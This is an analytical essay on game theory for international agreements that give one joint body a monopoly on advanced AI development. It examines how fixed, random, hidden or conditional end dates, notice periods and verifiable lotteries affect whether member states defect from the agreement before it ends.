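# Uncertain and conditional end dates as a guard against late defection in exclusive AI development agreements

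## The problem of a known end date

Under an exclusive artificial intelligence (AI) development agreement, member states agree that only one joint body may develop AI above a set level. Such agreements exist only as proposals so far. Some of their supporters want the monopoly to last for a limited time, which raises an old problem from game theory. If every member knows the day the agreement ends, each has a reason to cheat or get ready just before it, and the expectation of cheating can damage cooperation long before that day. The obvious remedies are to hide the date, draw it by lot, or let the agreement run until some condition holds.

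*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes one possible exclusive arrangement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models. A moratorium would bar everyone else from training runs above a certain amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. They would also check one another's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips, and restrict chip exports to states that stayed out or broke the rules. In return, members would share in whatever MAGIC produced. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

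Hausenloy and colleagues name no end date. Miotti has since gone further, calling for a ban on superintelligence in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligence AI While We Still Can* (2026). But most proposals to limit AI foresee an end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the main reason, which is that broad limits also give up the technology's benefits. Another reason is the danger of lock-in. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) asks for "at least a short-term monopoly", because a developer without rivals could slow down at the dangerous moments, and even a pause of a few months might be very valuable. But it also warns against settling major decisions permanently, and lists concentration of power among its main worries.

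A time limit can also make agreement easier, because states will sometimes accept terms for a few years that they would never accept permanently. Forethought's preferred precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of the 1960s, in which the United States held about 60% of the votes at first. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, countries quickly reached interim agreements that favoured the United States by promising to renegotiate later.

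### What a member could do before the end

Defection means breaking or undermining the agreement for one's own advantage. The clearest example is a secret training run above the limit, in a data centre unknown to the inspectors. Withholding cooperation is probably easier. Under MAGIC, the member governments do much of the enforcing, so a government could be lenient with its cloud companies, delay an inspection, or keep its best researchers at home. A host country could do more harm by taking full control of the project's data centres. Forethought considers the case in which the United States does this once AGI exists, and proposes giving all founding members kill switches as a guard.

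Members can also engage in permitted preparation, which means building up chips, staff or designs for use after the agreement ends, without breaching its text. A member might build data centres for ordinary commercial use, recruit engineers, and design on paper the model it will train as soon as the agreement ends. Which preparations are permitted depends on the drafting. MAGIC would catch some of this through its chip directory and its non-compete clauses for departing scientists, but a data centre that serves hospitals during the agreement could still be used to train the new model afterwards.

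Finke sees this problem in any fixed expiry, because developers who are confident that nobody will renew the agreement can spend the remaining time preparing for a bigger push. Drafters could extend the limits to cover preparation, but that would make them harder to enforce. Finke also cites build times that indicate how early preparation would start. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. A member that wants a new gigawatt-scale site running the day after expiry would have to break ground about a year earlier.

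Preparation also makes a later breach more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower starts a secret programme on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it starts after two years of honest compliance, it needs 5.74 months. The gap in capability has not changed in the meantime, but both sides' computing power has gone on doubling every six months, quite legally. (The inputs are a scenario, so the direction matters more than the decimals.)

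In Gan's 36-month pause, a follower that wants to overtake the leader in secret must start before about month 32. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could overtake it. In the last few months, legal preparation may well be more useful to the follower than illegal training, and an inspector who looks only for illegal training would miss this preparation.

### The restraint game

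The incentives are easier to see in a small model. Take two members. In each year each of them either restrains itself or defects. Restraint costs a member c = 1, the progress it gives up, and gives the other member b = 3, the safety of not facing a rival's unchecked programme. The two choices together produce these payoffs, with the row member's number first:

| | Other restrains | Other defects |
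|---|---|---|
| **Member restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Member defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. If the other member shows restraint, defecting gets a member 3 instead of 2. If the other defects, defecting gets a member 0 instead of −1. Either way, a member gains 1 by avoiding the burden of restraint, but if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would have had if both had shown restraint.

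This is a common picture of AI rivalry. Gan ranks the outcomes of a pause in the same order, with an unanswered breakout at the top and waiting while the rival advances at the bottom. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States and China are in this position, where stopping would be ideal but each worries that the other will race on. The model leaves out a good deal, including third countries, differences between the members, and breaches that stay secret for years. It assumes that each member learns at the end of the year what the other did.

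Repetition makes restraint possible. Suppose each member restrains until the other defects, then defects in every later year. A member that defects gains 1 that year and loses 2 in each later year in which restraint would otherwise have continued. In the first year of a five-year agreement, defecting looks like a bad choice because it gains 1 and loses 8. It still looks bad in year four, when it gains 1 and loses 2. Only year five looks unsafe, because there are no later years in which a defector could lose anything.

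### How one bad year spreads

The trouble in year five spreads to the earlier years. Backward induction, which is reasoning from the last period to the first, works as follows for the five-year agreement.

In year five the members play the game above for the last time. Each gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

In year four, each member can work out that the other will defect next year whatever happens now. Restraint this year therefore earns no reward next year, and the threat to answer cheating now with cheating next year is empty. Only this year's payoff matters, and it is higher by 1 for defecting, so both defect.

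In year three, both members know that they will defect in years four and five whatever they do now, so they defect in year three too. The same reasoning applies to year two and then to year one. Each member gets 0 over the five years instead of the 10 it could have had. This collapse from the end backwards is called unraveling.

One can also watch it as a race to move first. Suppose both members expect to restrain up to a certain year and defect from then on. Each would do better by starting one year earlier than the other:

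| Both plan to defect from | Total for each | Total for a member that starts a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 11 (defects in year five only) |
| Year five | 8 | 9 |
| Year four | 6 | 7 |
| Year three | 4 | 5 |
| Year two | 2 | 3 |
| Year one | 0 | – |

The extra point is always available, so no plan is stable until the members reach the bottom row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls constant defection the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans that neither side would want to change alone, no matter what point the game had reached. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that both players also defect at every stage of a finite game in a Nash equilibrium, a looser standard that requires only that neither side gain by changing its plan at the outset.

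### What the argument needs

The logic is tight, but it rests on four assumptions, and a remedy has to break at least one of them.

The reasoning needs a known last year to start from, after which there is nothing to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument, apparently due to Kavka, that a known upper limit is enough, because the reasoning can start from a year that everyone knows the agreement cannot outlast. This matters for any scheme with a backstop date, a latest date by which the agreement ends even if nothing else has ended it.

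The members must also have common knowledge of that year: each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis, in 1969.) The induction uses one more layer of this knowledge for each year it moves back. To defect in year five, a member need only know that the year is the last. To defect in year four, it must be sure that the other will defect in year five regardless, so it must know that the other knows. To defect in year three, it must also know that the other knows that it knows. Reaching year one takes five layers, and doubt at any of them can stop the induction earlier.

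The argument requires the players to be rational and to keep believing this of each other. Even after seeing four years of faithful restraint, a member must remain certain that the other would defect at every opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, in practice, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds. This weakens the prediction that cooperation will collapse from the first day. It gives much less reason to doubt end-game defection, which occurs because the agreement is close to its end and little future cooperation is left to lose. With AI, a secret programme might do the most harm in the final year.

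Finally, the backward induction requires that a defector have nothing to lose afterwards. In the restraint game, cheating in year five gains a member 1. If that member would then lose more than 1, through lost trade or partners refusing the next treaty, restraint becomes the better choice in year five and the induction never begins. It is hard to judge how much this helps with AI. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply where members cannot shut down one another's computing, but thinks the value of reputation depends on continued gains from trade, which are uncertain once some states have advanced AI and others do not. If the defector gained a decisive lead, the cheated side would have little power to punish it. Likewise, in Gan's model, no later punishment follows a breakout that the rival fails to answer in time.

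### Random, hidden and conditional ends

With a random end, a lottery with public odds decides when the agreement stops, and nobody knows the result in advance. Members therefore can't be certain in any year that it is the last, provided the lottery has no backstop date.

With a hidden end, someone has fixed the date but keeps it from some or all members. If nobody finds out, then here too no member knows which year is the last. If one member learns the date, that member knows its last year, but the date is still not common knowledge as long as the other member does not know it. In theory, even a very small gap in common knowledge can make cooperation possible, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*.

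An agreement with a conditional end lasts until a stated event or finding occurs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt that would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Such a condition keeps members from knowing which year will be the last only to the extent that they cannot see the event coming. If everyone can watch the event approach, the condition works rather like a fixed date.

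None of the three changes what a member has to lose after the end, or makes anyone less calculating. They work on information alone.

Two numbers describe that information. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that the agreement ends after the current period. The continuation probability, q, is the chance that it continues into the next period, so q = 1 − h. Suppose a public lottery at the close of each year has a one-in-five chance of ending the agreement. Then h is 0.2, q is 0.8, and the agreement lasts five years on average, the same as the fixed term above. It has about a 33% chance of lasting beyond its fifth year. Under the fixed term, q is 1 for four years and then drops to 0, whereas under the lottery it stays at 0.8 for as long as the agreement lasts. If the end is hidden or conditional, there may be no official value of q, and each member acts on its own estimate, which can shift with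 every rumour or test result.

Whether a remedy is good enough depends on how it affects defection. It might prevent defection, so that members restrain themselves until the agreement ends. It might only postpone defection, if members hold back while the end seems far off and cheat once a backstop date or a nearly satisfied condition brings the end close. Or it might shift defection from secret training to spying on whoever keeps the date, pressuring the experts who judge the condition, or making permitted preparations. For example, a lottery might stop every illegal training run while each member stockpiled chips in case the next draw ended the agreement.

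## Theory: drawing the end at random

The one-in-five lottery has no known last year from which backward induction could start, but that alone doesn't make restraint worthwhile. A lottery with a 90% chance of ending the agreement each year has no known last year either, and in the restraint game both members would defect under it from the start. The chance of continuing has to be high enough that the expected benefit of future restraint outweighs what a member gains by cheating.

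### How likely the agreement must be to continue

Suppose the members again answer any defection by defecting for good, a plan that game theorists call a trigger strategy. While restraint lasts, each member gets b − c a year. The agreement reaches its second year with probability q, its third with probability q², and so on, so the expected total is

(b − c) × (1 + q + q² + …) = (b − c) / (1 − q)

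A member that defects now gets b this year, because the other is still holding back, and 0 in every later year. Restraint is at least as good as defection if

(b − c) / (1 − q) ≥ b, which simplifies to q ≥ c/b

With c = 1 and b = 3, the agreement must have at least a one-in-three chance of continuing for restraint to hold. The one-in-five lottery (q = 0.8) is well above this threshold, and restraint is worth 10 compared with 3 for defection. At q = 0.2, restraint is worth only 2.5, so members defect. Full restraint over the fixed five-year term would also have earned 10, but backward induction ruled it out.

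Salmi (2024) finds the same ratio in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, for a business partnership that either partner may have to leave. If working lowers a partner's own payoff by P and raises the other's by R, trigger strategies can keep both working when the chance that neither leaves is at least P/R.

Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that constant defection remains an equilibrium in games of indefinite length, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Members still have to expect restraint from each other, and a lottery cannot create that expectation.

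The relevant q also depends on every other way the agreement might end. If there is a 10% chance each year that war, a change of government or a walkout destroys it, the one-in-five lottery gives a q of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Impatience has a similar effect, since a government that values next year's benefits 5% less than this year's behaves as if q were about 0.68. In the simple game, that is still well above the q needed to sustain cooperation.

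### Slow detection and a lasting prize

There is less room once the model includes two features of AI development. So far each member has learned at the end of the year what the other did, but a secret training run could stay secret for longer. Let L be the number of years between the start of a breach and the other member's response, so that L = 1 is the case above. The defector now collects b for up to L years instead of one, and the condition becomes

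q^L ≥ c/b

The left-hand side is the chance that the agreement is still in force when the punishment arrives. If it has already ended, the punishment takes nothing away. In the running example, longer lags require these odds:

| Detection lag (years) | Lowest workable q | Shortest workable average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.6 |

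As a rule of thumb for these payoffs, the agreement must last, on average, about as long as a breach can stay hidden. The one-in-five lottery works if a breach stays hidden for four years but narrowly fails at five.

Inspectors might instead find a breach with probability p each year. If they never accuse an innocent member, restraint holds when p is at least ch / ((b − c)q). Under the one-in-five lottery, that is only 12.5% a year, but this assumes that a cheat gains no more than 1 point for each year of cheating.

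A breach may also bring something that later punishment can't take away, such as a finished model or a military advantage. Call the value of this lasting prize g, and suppose that the first member to defect gets it. Defection is then worth b + g, so restraint requires

(b − c) / h ≥ b + g, or h ≤ (b − c) / (b + g)

Under the one-in-five lottery, the largest prize that members could resist is 7. A prize of 17 requires a hazard of at most 10% a year, which means an average life of ten years. A prize of 197 requires a hazard of at most 1%, or an average life of a century. Slow detection lowers the largest prize that members could resist, which falls from 17 to about 9.7 with a 10% hazard and a four-year lag.

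A decisive technological lead, one that would leave the other side unable to catch up or retaliate, corresponds to a very large g and can make a random end date ineffective. If the agreement never ended but governments discounted the future by 5% a year, continued restraint would be worth 2 / 0.05 = 40 points, so any prize above 37 would make defection the better choice. When even a permanent agreement would fail, a temporary one would fail too, however its end date was set. Much therefore depends on what governments believe about g. A government that expects the first unchecked system to escape its makers' control would estimate a low g, perhaps below zero, while one that expects lasting military dominance would estimate a g too high for any random end date to prevent defection.

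Inspection might still help in that case, because a prize that arrives only when a project is finished is lost if inspectors stop the project first. But the time available to them can shrink. In Gan's model, a secret programme needs a year to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. Inspectors who need eight months to find such a programme would find it in time at the start of the pause but not two years later.

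Even a lottery with constant odds can fail if the prize becomes easier to win, or more valuable, with every year of legal growth in computing power. If g rises from 7 to 17, the highest tolerable hazard falls from 20% to 10%. A one-in-five lottery that worked at first would eventually stop working, and if the members could foresee when, they could reason backwards from that year just as they would from an expiry date. To avoid this, drafters would have to lower the hazard as the agreement aged or limit the growth in computing power.

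### Why the shape of the lottery matters

The phrase "random end" covers lotteries with very different effects. Suppose the members draw the end date once, with an equal chance for each of years 1 to 10, and nobody looks at the result. As the years pass without an end, fewer dates remain and the hazard rises:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
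| Chance that the agreement ends now, if it has lasted this long | 10% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 17% | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |

If the agreement reaches year ten, both members know that it is about to end, so both defect. In year nine the agreement has a 50% chance of continuing, well above the threshold of one third, but it can only continue into year ten, when both will defect anyway. Restraint in year nine therefore brings no later benefit, and both defect that year too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year one, even though the agreement has only a 10% chance of reaching year ten.

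This agreement lasts 5.5 years on average. A yearly lottery with a constant hazard of two in eleven, about 18%, has the same average and can support restraint throughout. Drafters can therefore learn very little from the average length about whether restraint will hold. In Arribas and Urbano (2000), *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon*, cooperation likewise depends on how the probability is spread over the possible end dates. Manuel and Tejada (1995), in *Reciprocal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated with random horizon*, derive conditions for cooperation between players who copy each other's last move, including cases in which the hazard steadily rises or falls.

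Philosophers and game theorists have argued about the bounded lottery since the 1980s. Carroll (1987), in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, modelled games whose length is uncertain but finite, and concluded that cooperation is never an equilibrium in them. Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied that such games are fixed-length games in another form, and instead proposed a model with a probability of continuing.

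The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the dispute with a shopkeeper and a customer. The shopkeeper can't make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years, so the two can't do business more than 10^12 times. However, the induction works from such a limit only if both know today the exact day on which the chance of another sale drops to zero. The Encyclopedia calls that implausible, and for shopkeepers it surely is, but a treaty with a backstop date would give its members this knowledge.

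In strict theory, a distant backstop does as much harm as a near one. *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of 7 to 17 rounds in which players knew both limits, and notes that backward induction predicts defection in every round. But with a backstop in year 30, members would need thirty layers of common knowledge to reason back to the first year, and doubt at any layer could stop the reasoning.

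The stakes are also tiny at the outset, since the one-in-five lottery has about a 0.15% chance of reaching year 30. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show that cooperation can survive in long finite games if players ignore small gains. They also object that a gain that is small compared with the whole game may be large compared with what is left near the end. A distant backstop would therefore probably do little damage in the early years but bring on end-game defection if the agreement ever came close to it.

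A yearly lottery with constant odds and no backstop has no such weak point, because the agreement's expected time left is the same however old it is. The lottery also leaves no secret to leak, because no result exists before its draw. A date drawn once and sealed must be stored somewhere, and one member might learn it.

A yearly lottery produces agreements of widely varying lengths. If the chance of ending is one in five each year, the agreement has a 20% chance of ending after a single year, an 11% chance of lasting more than ten years, and about a 1% chance of lasting more than twenty. Drafters who think one year is too short can safely guarantee a minimum, for example by holding no draw in the first three years. Members then have even more to lose by cheating early, and the lottery still deters cheating in later years. A guaranteed maximum has the opposite effect, giving members less to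 lose by cheating.

### Odds that change over time

The actual odds that an agreement will survive may drift even if the official lottery never changes. If they sink too low, removing the last year doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Becker and Cudd's observation that backward induction works even without an upper limit on the number of rounds, if everyone knows that the odds of continuing will fall and stay too low to deter defection.

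Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the continuation probability declines towards one half. One version of their game is the restraint game with b = 5 and c = 3, where the threshold is 0.6. The probability eventually drops below 0.6 for good, so constant defection is the only equilibrium, even though the game could go on forever and the probability may start close to 1. When they reduce the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner from 5 to 4, the threshold falls to one half. The same sequence of probabilities never drops below that threshold, and cooperation becomes possible.

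Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied the more extreme case in which the odds of continuing fall towards zero. This rules out cooperation in a game like the restraint game, which has few possible moves and a single equilibrium. But Benoît and Krishna report that some cooperation can survive if players choose their degree of cooperation on a smooth scale and the odds fall slowly enough. If q_t is the probability of continuing into period t, the sum of the terms (ln q_t) / 2^t must stay finite. Even odds of one in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand would meet this condition.

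The reason is that a member may lose almost nothing by showing a little restraint. Suppose it can choose any level of restraint x between 0 and 1, losing x² itself and giving the other member a benefit of 3x. At full restraint it loses 1 and gives 3, as before. At a tenth of full restraint, it loses only 0.01 and gives 0.3, so even poor odds of continuing are enough to sustain that restraint. With a constant q of 0.1, the members could sustain 30% of full restraint. As the odds declined further, their restraint would shrink gradually instead of collapsing suddenly as in the all-or-nothing game. This might apply to a ceiling on computing power, which members can observe more or less strictly. It gives little reassurance about a secret project to build a forbidden system, which a member either starts or doesn't.

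The odds of continuing can also change at random. Baye and Jansen (1996) studied discount factors, which can stand for these odds, that take a new random value each period. Barlo and Ürgün (2011), in *Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games*, report that the usual range of cooperative outcomes remained possible if players moved before learning the current value, but full cooperation was impossible if they learned it first.

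For example, suppose that in the restraint game the agreement has a 90% chance of continuing in half of all years (good years) and a 10% chance in the other half (bad years). If members learn which kind of year it is only after they have acted, they face an average chance of 50%, which is above the threshold. They restrain themselves every year, and each expects a total of 4 points. If they learn it beforehand, restraint in a bad year protects only a 10% chance of those 4 points, or 0.4, while defecting gains 1, so they defect. The best they can then do is forgive defections in bad years and resume restraint in good ones, which cuts each member's expected total to 2.

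Salmi describes Baye and Jansen's equilibrium in similar terms, with players cooperating when the odds of continuing are high and defecting when they are low. This equilibrium comes close to full cooperation only if low odds are extremely rare. A price-fixing cartel may be able to tolerate an occasional year of defection, but in an AI agreement a single year of open defection could be enough to train the forbidden system. Members should therefore choose before each draw, and nobody should publish a forecast of the draw's odds that varies from year to year.

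Political odds are harder to keep constant. Barlo and Ürgün analysed odds that drift, with each year's value building on the last, and can come arbitrarily close to zero. Cooperation was still possible in their model, but if the game lasts long enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma almost surely includes a run of consecutive defections of any given length. An exclusive arrangement whose political support drifted in this way could break down for years at a time, even if the official lottery's odds stayed constant.

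### Giving notice

Under a pure lottery, the agreement ends on the day of the draw. Most governments would probably want a notice period between the announcement that the agreement will end and its actual end. But after the announcement, the members are in a finite game of known length, and by backward induction both defect throughout it.

Before the announcement, the earlier reasoning still holds, but q is now the chance that no announcement comes this year. Members get 0 during the notice period whether or not they behaved well before it, so the threshold remains c/b. The lottery can therefore confine defection to the notice period, but not eliminate it. With a one-in-five chance of an announcement each year and one year's notice, members would show restraint for five years on average and then defect for one.

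Giving notice can still reduce the preparation that the agreement permits. Suppose that being ready on the day the agreement ends is worth A to a member, and that staying ready costs k a year in idle chips and retained staff. Under a fixed date, the member pays k once, in the final year, if A is greater than k. Under a lottery without notice, it must decide every year whether to prepare, with only a chance h that the agreement will end that year, so it prepares only if hA is greater than k. If h is one in five, the lottery stops preparation completely when the advantage is worth less than 5k. If the advantage is worth more, the member stays ready all the time, which is worse than preparing only in the final year under a fixed date.

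A year's notice would remove much of the need to prepare in advance. Finke's build times for large data centres run from four to twelve months, so a member could wait for the announcement and then start building. But during that year, the threat of ending cooperation would no longer deter anyone. Three months' notice would leave less time to complete an illegal training run, but it would be too short to build a data centre, so members would go back to preparing in advance. Drafters can't fully avoid both problems by adjusting the length of the notice.

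The members may be able to make the notice period itself safer. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that cooperation is possible in many games of known length. In a later synthesis, they explain that the final phase must have more than one equilibrium, so that players can reward good behaviour with a better one and punish bad behaviour with a worse one. The restraint game has only one equilibrium, but relations between the members after the agreement might have several.

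Suppose that once the agreement has ended, the members can open their markets for AI services to each other. Each gains 3 if both do so, and neither gains anything if only one does. It is stable for both markets to be open or for both to be closed, so the members can credibly agree to open them only if the notice period passes without a breach. A member that cheats in the last year then gains 1 but loses 3. If cheating also brought a lasting prize of 17, the open markets would have to be worth at least 18 to each member, and a decisive lead could be worth more than anything the other side could offer.

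Little theory deals with notice directly. Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, allow public information about a game's length to change during play, as it would after an announcement. Their results concern zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about.

### A draw that everyone can check

In the models, everyone sees and trusts the result of the lottery. Benoît and Krishna call such a lottery a publicly observed randomizing device. Delegates could hold one with five balls in an urn, but members absent from the room would have to trust those who were there. A randomness beacon would avoid that. This service publishes a fresh, unpredictable number at regular intervals, with a digital signature and a time stamp, and keeps a permanent record of past numbers.

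The treaty would specify the rule in advance, for example that the agreement ends if the first number published after noon on 31 December is divisible by five. Nobody knows the number before noon, and afterwards anyone can check its signature and whether it is divisible by five. If the treaty also requires members to file their compliance reports before noon, they cannot adjust the reports to suit the result.

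A beacon run by one government is unlikely to satisfy that government's rivals, since the operator might choose the number or see it early. The members could generate the number together. Each picks a secret number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which fixes the choice without revealing it. They then reveal their numbers, check them against the fingerprints, and add them up. If the sum is divisible by five, the agreement ends. As long as one member picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the reveal, the others can't control the total.

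A known weakness of this procedure is that the last member to reveal its number can work out the result first, and may refuse to reveal the number if it dislikes the result. The treaty could treat a refusal as a breach, or the members could split each number into shares beforehand, so that a large enough group of them can reconstruct a missing number. A slower method is to feed the sum into a calculation that takes hours to perform but seconds to check, so that nobody knows the result before the deadline for revealing has passed. Members can use these methods to prove what the draw decided, but not to prove that a government unhappy with the result will honour it.

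## Theory: hiding the end, and the role of reputation

The founders of an agreement could also fix its last day at the start and keep it secret. Backward induction works only if the last year is common knowledge, so in theory even a badly kept secret can protect cooperation. Members may still have reason to restrain themselves even if they know the date almost exactly and know that the others do too.

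### How small a doubt is enough

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved that players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds if they fall even slightly short of common knowledge of T. In his model, the players always know T to within a fixed margin of K rounds. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the margin is a single round. With probability 1 − ε they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT, meaning that each player knows T, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for εT steps. T also deviates from its average by an exponentially small amount, which must mean that deviations are extremely unlikely, since a game can't last a fraction of a round.

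For example, in a game of about 1,000 rounds with ε at 1%, the players have a 99% chance of knowing the exact length, and their knowledge goes ten layers deep. Backward induction uses up one layer for each round, so it can rule out cooperation only in the last ten rounds.

Suppose an agreement will end after year five, and both members, A and B, know this. In year four, A restrains itself if it thinks B may not know the end date, because a B that didn't know would reward A's restraint in year five. In year three, B restrains itself if it thinks A may have this doubt, because A would then reward B's restraint in year four. By year two, the doubt that matters is already hard to put into words. A knows that B knows the date, but thinks B may not know that A knows this.

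As with a lottery, a member who has the doubt must believe there is at least a c/b chance, one in three in the restraint game, that the other will reward its restraint. But the doubt can come at the end of a long chain of beliefs, in a situation that almost never arises, which is why a tiny departure from common knowledge can have a large effect.

The theorem shows only that restraint is possible. It covers every outcome in which each member gets at least 0, the payoff it could secure by itself in the restraint game. Those outcomes include constant defection, as well as one member restraining itself every year while the other cheats every second year, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5 respectively. Treaty drafters also cannot shape governments' beliefs as precisely as the theorem requires.

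Renault (1997), in *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, needed less precision. In this model, each player knows an upper bound on the game's length but thinks that the other may overestimate the length. If enough rounds remain and the players care enough about the future, they can sustain any outcome that both strictly prefer to a one-round equilibrium. Two governments would be in roughly this position if each privately expected the agreement to collapse by 2040 and thought that the other might be more optimistic. (Experimenters have tried something similar, giving human players different signals about the last round.)

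### When each member has its own deadline

Salmi explains such private knowledge most clearly. Each member privately knows a date by which it will leave, and the agreement ends when the first of these dates arrives. For instance, a government might have secretly decided to withdraw after its next election. Let δ be the chance that a member's date does not arrive in a given period. If there are two members and their dates are independent, the agreement continues with probability q = δ².

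Suppose each member restrains itself until the other defects or until its own last year, when it defects. A member in its second-last year knows it will defect next year. It still has a reason to restrain itself now, because the other member probably has a later end date and will respond with restraint next year. The chance of that is δ², so restraint is worthwhile if δ² ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be at least about 0.58.

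This is the same threshold, q ≥ c/b, that applies when nobody knows any dates. The members therefore lose only the final year of cooperation when each privately knows its own departure date. However, the departing member cooperates in the second-last year so that it can exploit a trusting partner in the last, when it gets 3 points and its partner gets −1. This hardly affects the average over a long partnership, but in an AI agreement, one unanswered year of secret training might be what the members had hoped to prevent. Under a yearly lottery, no member would know when to start that training.

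The members' end dates may also coincide, because the same election result or sealed date could end the agreement for both. Let α be the probability that they coincide, and suppose they are otherwise independent. A member in its second-last year now has to worry that the other is also in its second-last year and will defect next year whatever happens.

The dates are also more likely to coincide if the agreement has lasted this long. If they were independent, the other member's date would have come first about half the time and ended the agreement. An α of 0.5 at the outset therefore rises to about two in three by the second-last year. That leaves a one-in-three chance that restraint will be rewarded, which is exactly the minimum needed. In general, simple trigger strategies require a low enough hazard and an α below (b − c)/(b + c).

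Salmi's main theorem is that if members use mixed strategies, long cooperation is possible for any α below 1 as the hazard becomes small. A member using a mixed strategy chooses between restraint and defection at random, with set odds. Each member always restrains itself while its own date is far off, and starts randomising as the date approaches. If the other member has not defected by then, that is evidence that the other's date is probably not so near, which keeps restraint worthwhile for a little longer. The number of years spent randomising does not grow with the agreement's length, so those years are a small part of a long agreement.

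One variant of the model comes very close to a hidden end. There is a single end date, and each member independently learns it with probability α. For the restraint game with α = 0.9, Salmi's equations give the following pattern for the last five years:

| Years left after this one | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other is uninformed, if nobody has defected yet | 10% | 11% | 30% | 33% | 90% |
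| Chance that an informed member restrains itself this year | 89% | 29% | 86% | 6% | 0% |

Before these five years, everyone shows restraint, provided the hazard is low enough for an uninformed member to want to continue. With α at 99%, the risky phase covers the last nine years, and at 99.9% the last thirteen, so even a very poorly kept secret can protect the early years of a long agreement.

It does much less for the last few years. If both members have learned the end date, there is about a 93% chance that at least one has defected by the time three years remain.

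### Telling members privately

Salmi uses this to advise organisations that are about to break up a team. Telling each worker privately may damage cooperation less than a public announcement, because the workers remain unsure what their colleagues know. A treaty's secretariat could similarly tell each government separately that the treaty would soon end, which might avoid the defection expected after a public announcement.

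But the doubt has to be genuine. If the treaty requires letters to go to all members on the same day, a member that receives one knows the others have too, and the letters amount to a public announcement. To keep the doubt, the secretariat would have to leave members out at random, perhaps one time in ten. Governments would probably be reluctant to sign a treaty under which their rival might get the letter and they might not.

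Salmi also suggests that the result could fail if players gradually learned each other's dates by waiting. The randomising phase would then have to grow longer, and full cooperation would end early. Espionage could have this effect. A rival with a 5% chance each year of stealing the date has about a 40% chance of having it after ten years.

Private notice would also make an orderly handover harder. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players with very many layers of shared knowledge can still behave quite differently from players with common knowledge. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, work through the proof with two people, Lizzi and Joanna, who each choose action A or B and do well only if their choices match. The right choice is A with probability 0.51 and B otherwise. If both choose correctly, each gets 2, but anyone who chooses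 B alone loses 4.

Only Lizzi learns which action is right. If it is B, Lizzi's computer sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms receipt, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. If each message has a small chance of being lost, say 1%, the exchange averages about 100 messages. By then both players know that B is right, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, but both still choose A.

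If Joanna receives nothing, most likely Lizzi sent nothing because A is right, so Joanna chooses A. If Lizzi sends a message and receives no confirmation, either her message or Joanna's confirmation was lost, and it is slightly more likely that her message was. In that case Joanna will choose A, so if Lizzi chose B, she would more likely than not be alone in doing so. B would then earn her less than −1 on average, while A earns 0 in this case, so she chooses A. The same reasoning applies to Joanna at the next message, and so on for every message after it.

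Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and real officials would surely act after a few confirmations. The example still matters for how an agreement should end. Suppose members are meant to move together to a common safety standard on the last day, and a member that moves alone suffers for it. They would want the date to be common knowledge, which only a public announcement can easily achieve. But before that date, the same common knowledge destroys their restraint. Drafters who follow Salmi's advice may get better behaviour near the end but a more confused handover.

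### A reputation for restraint

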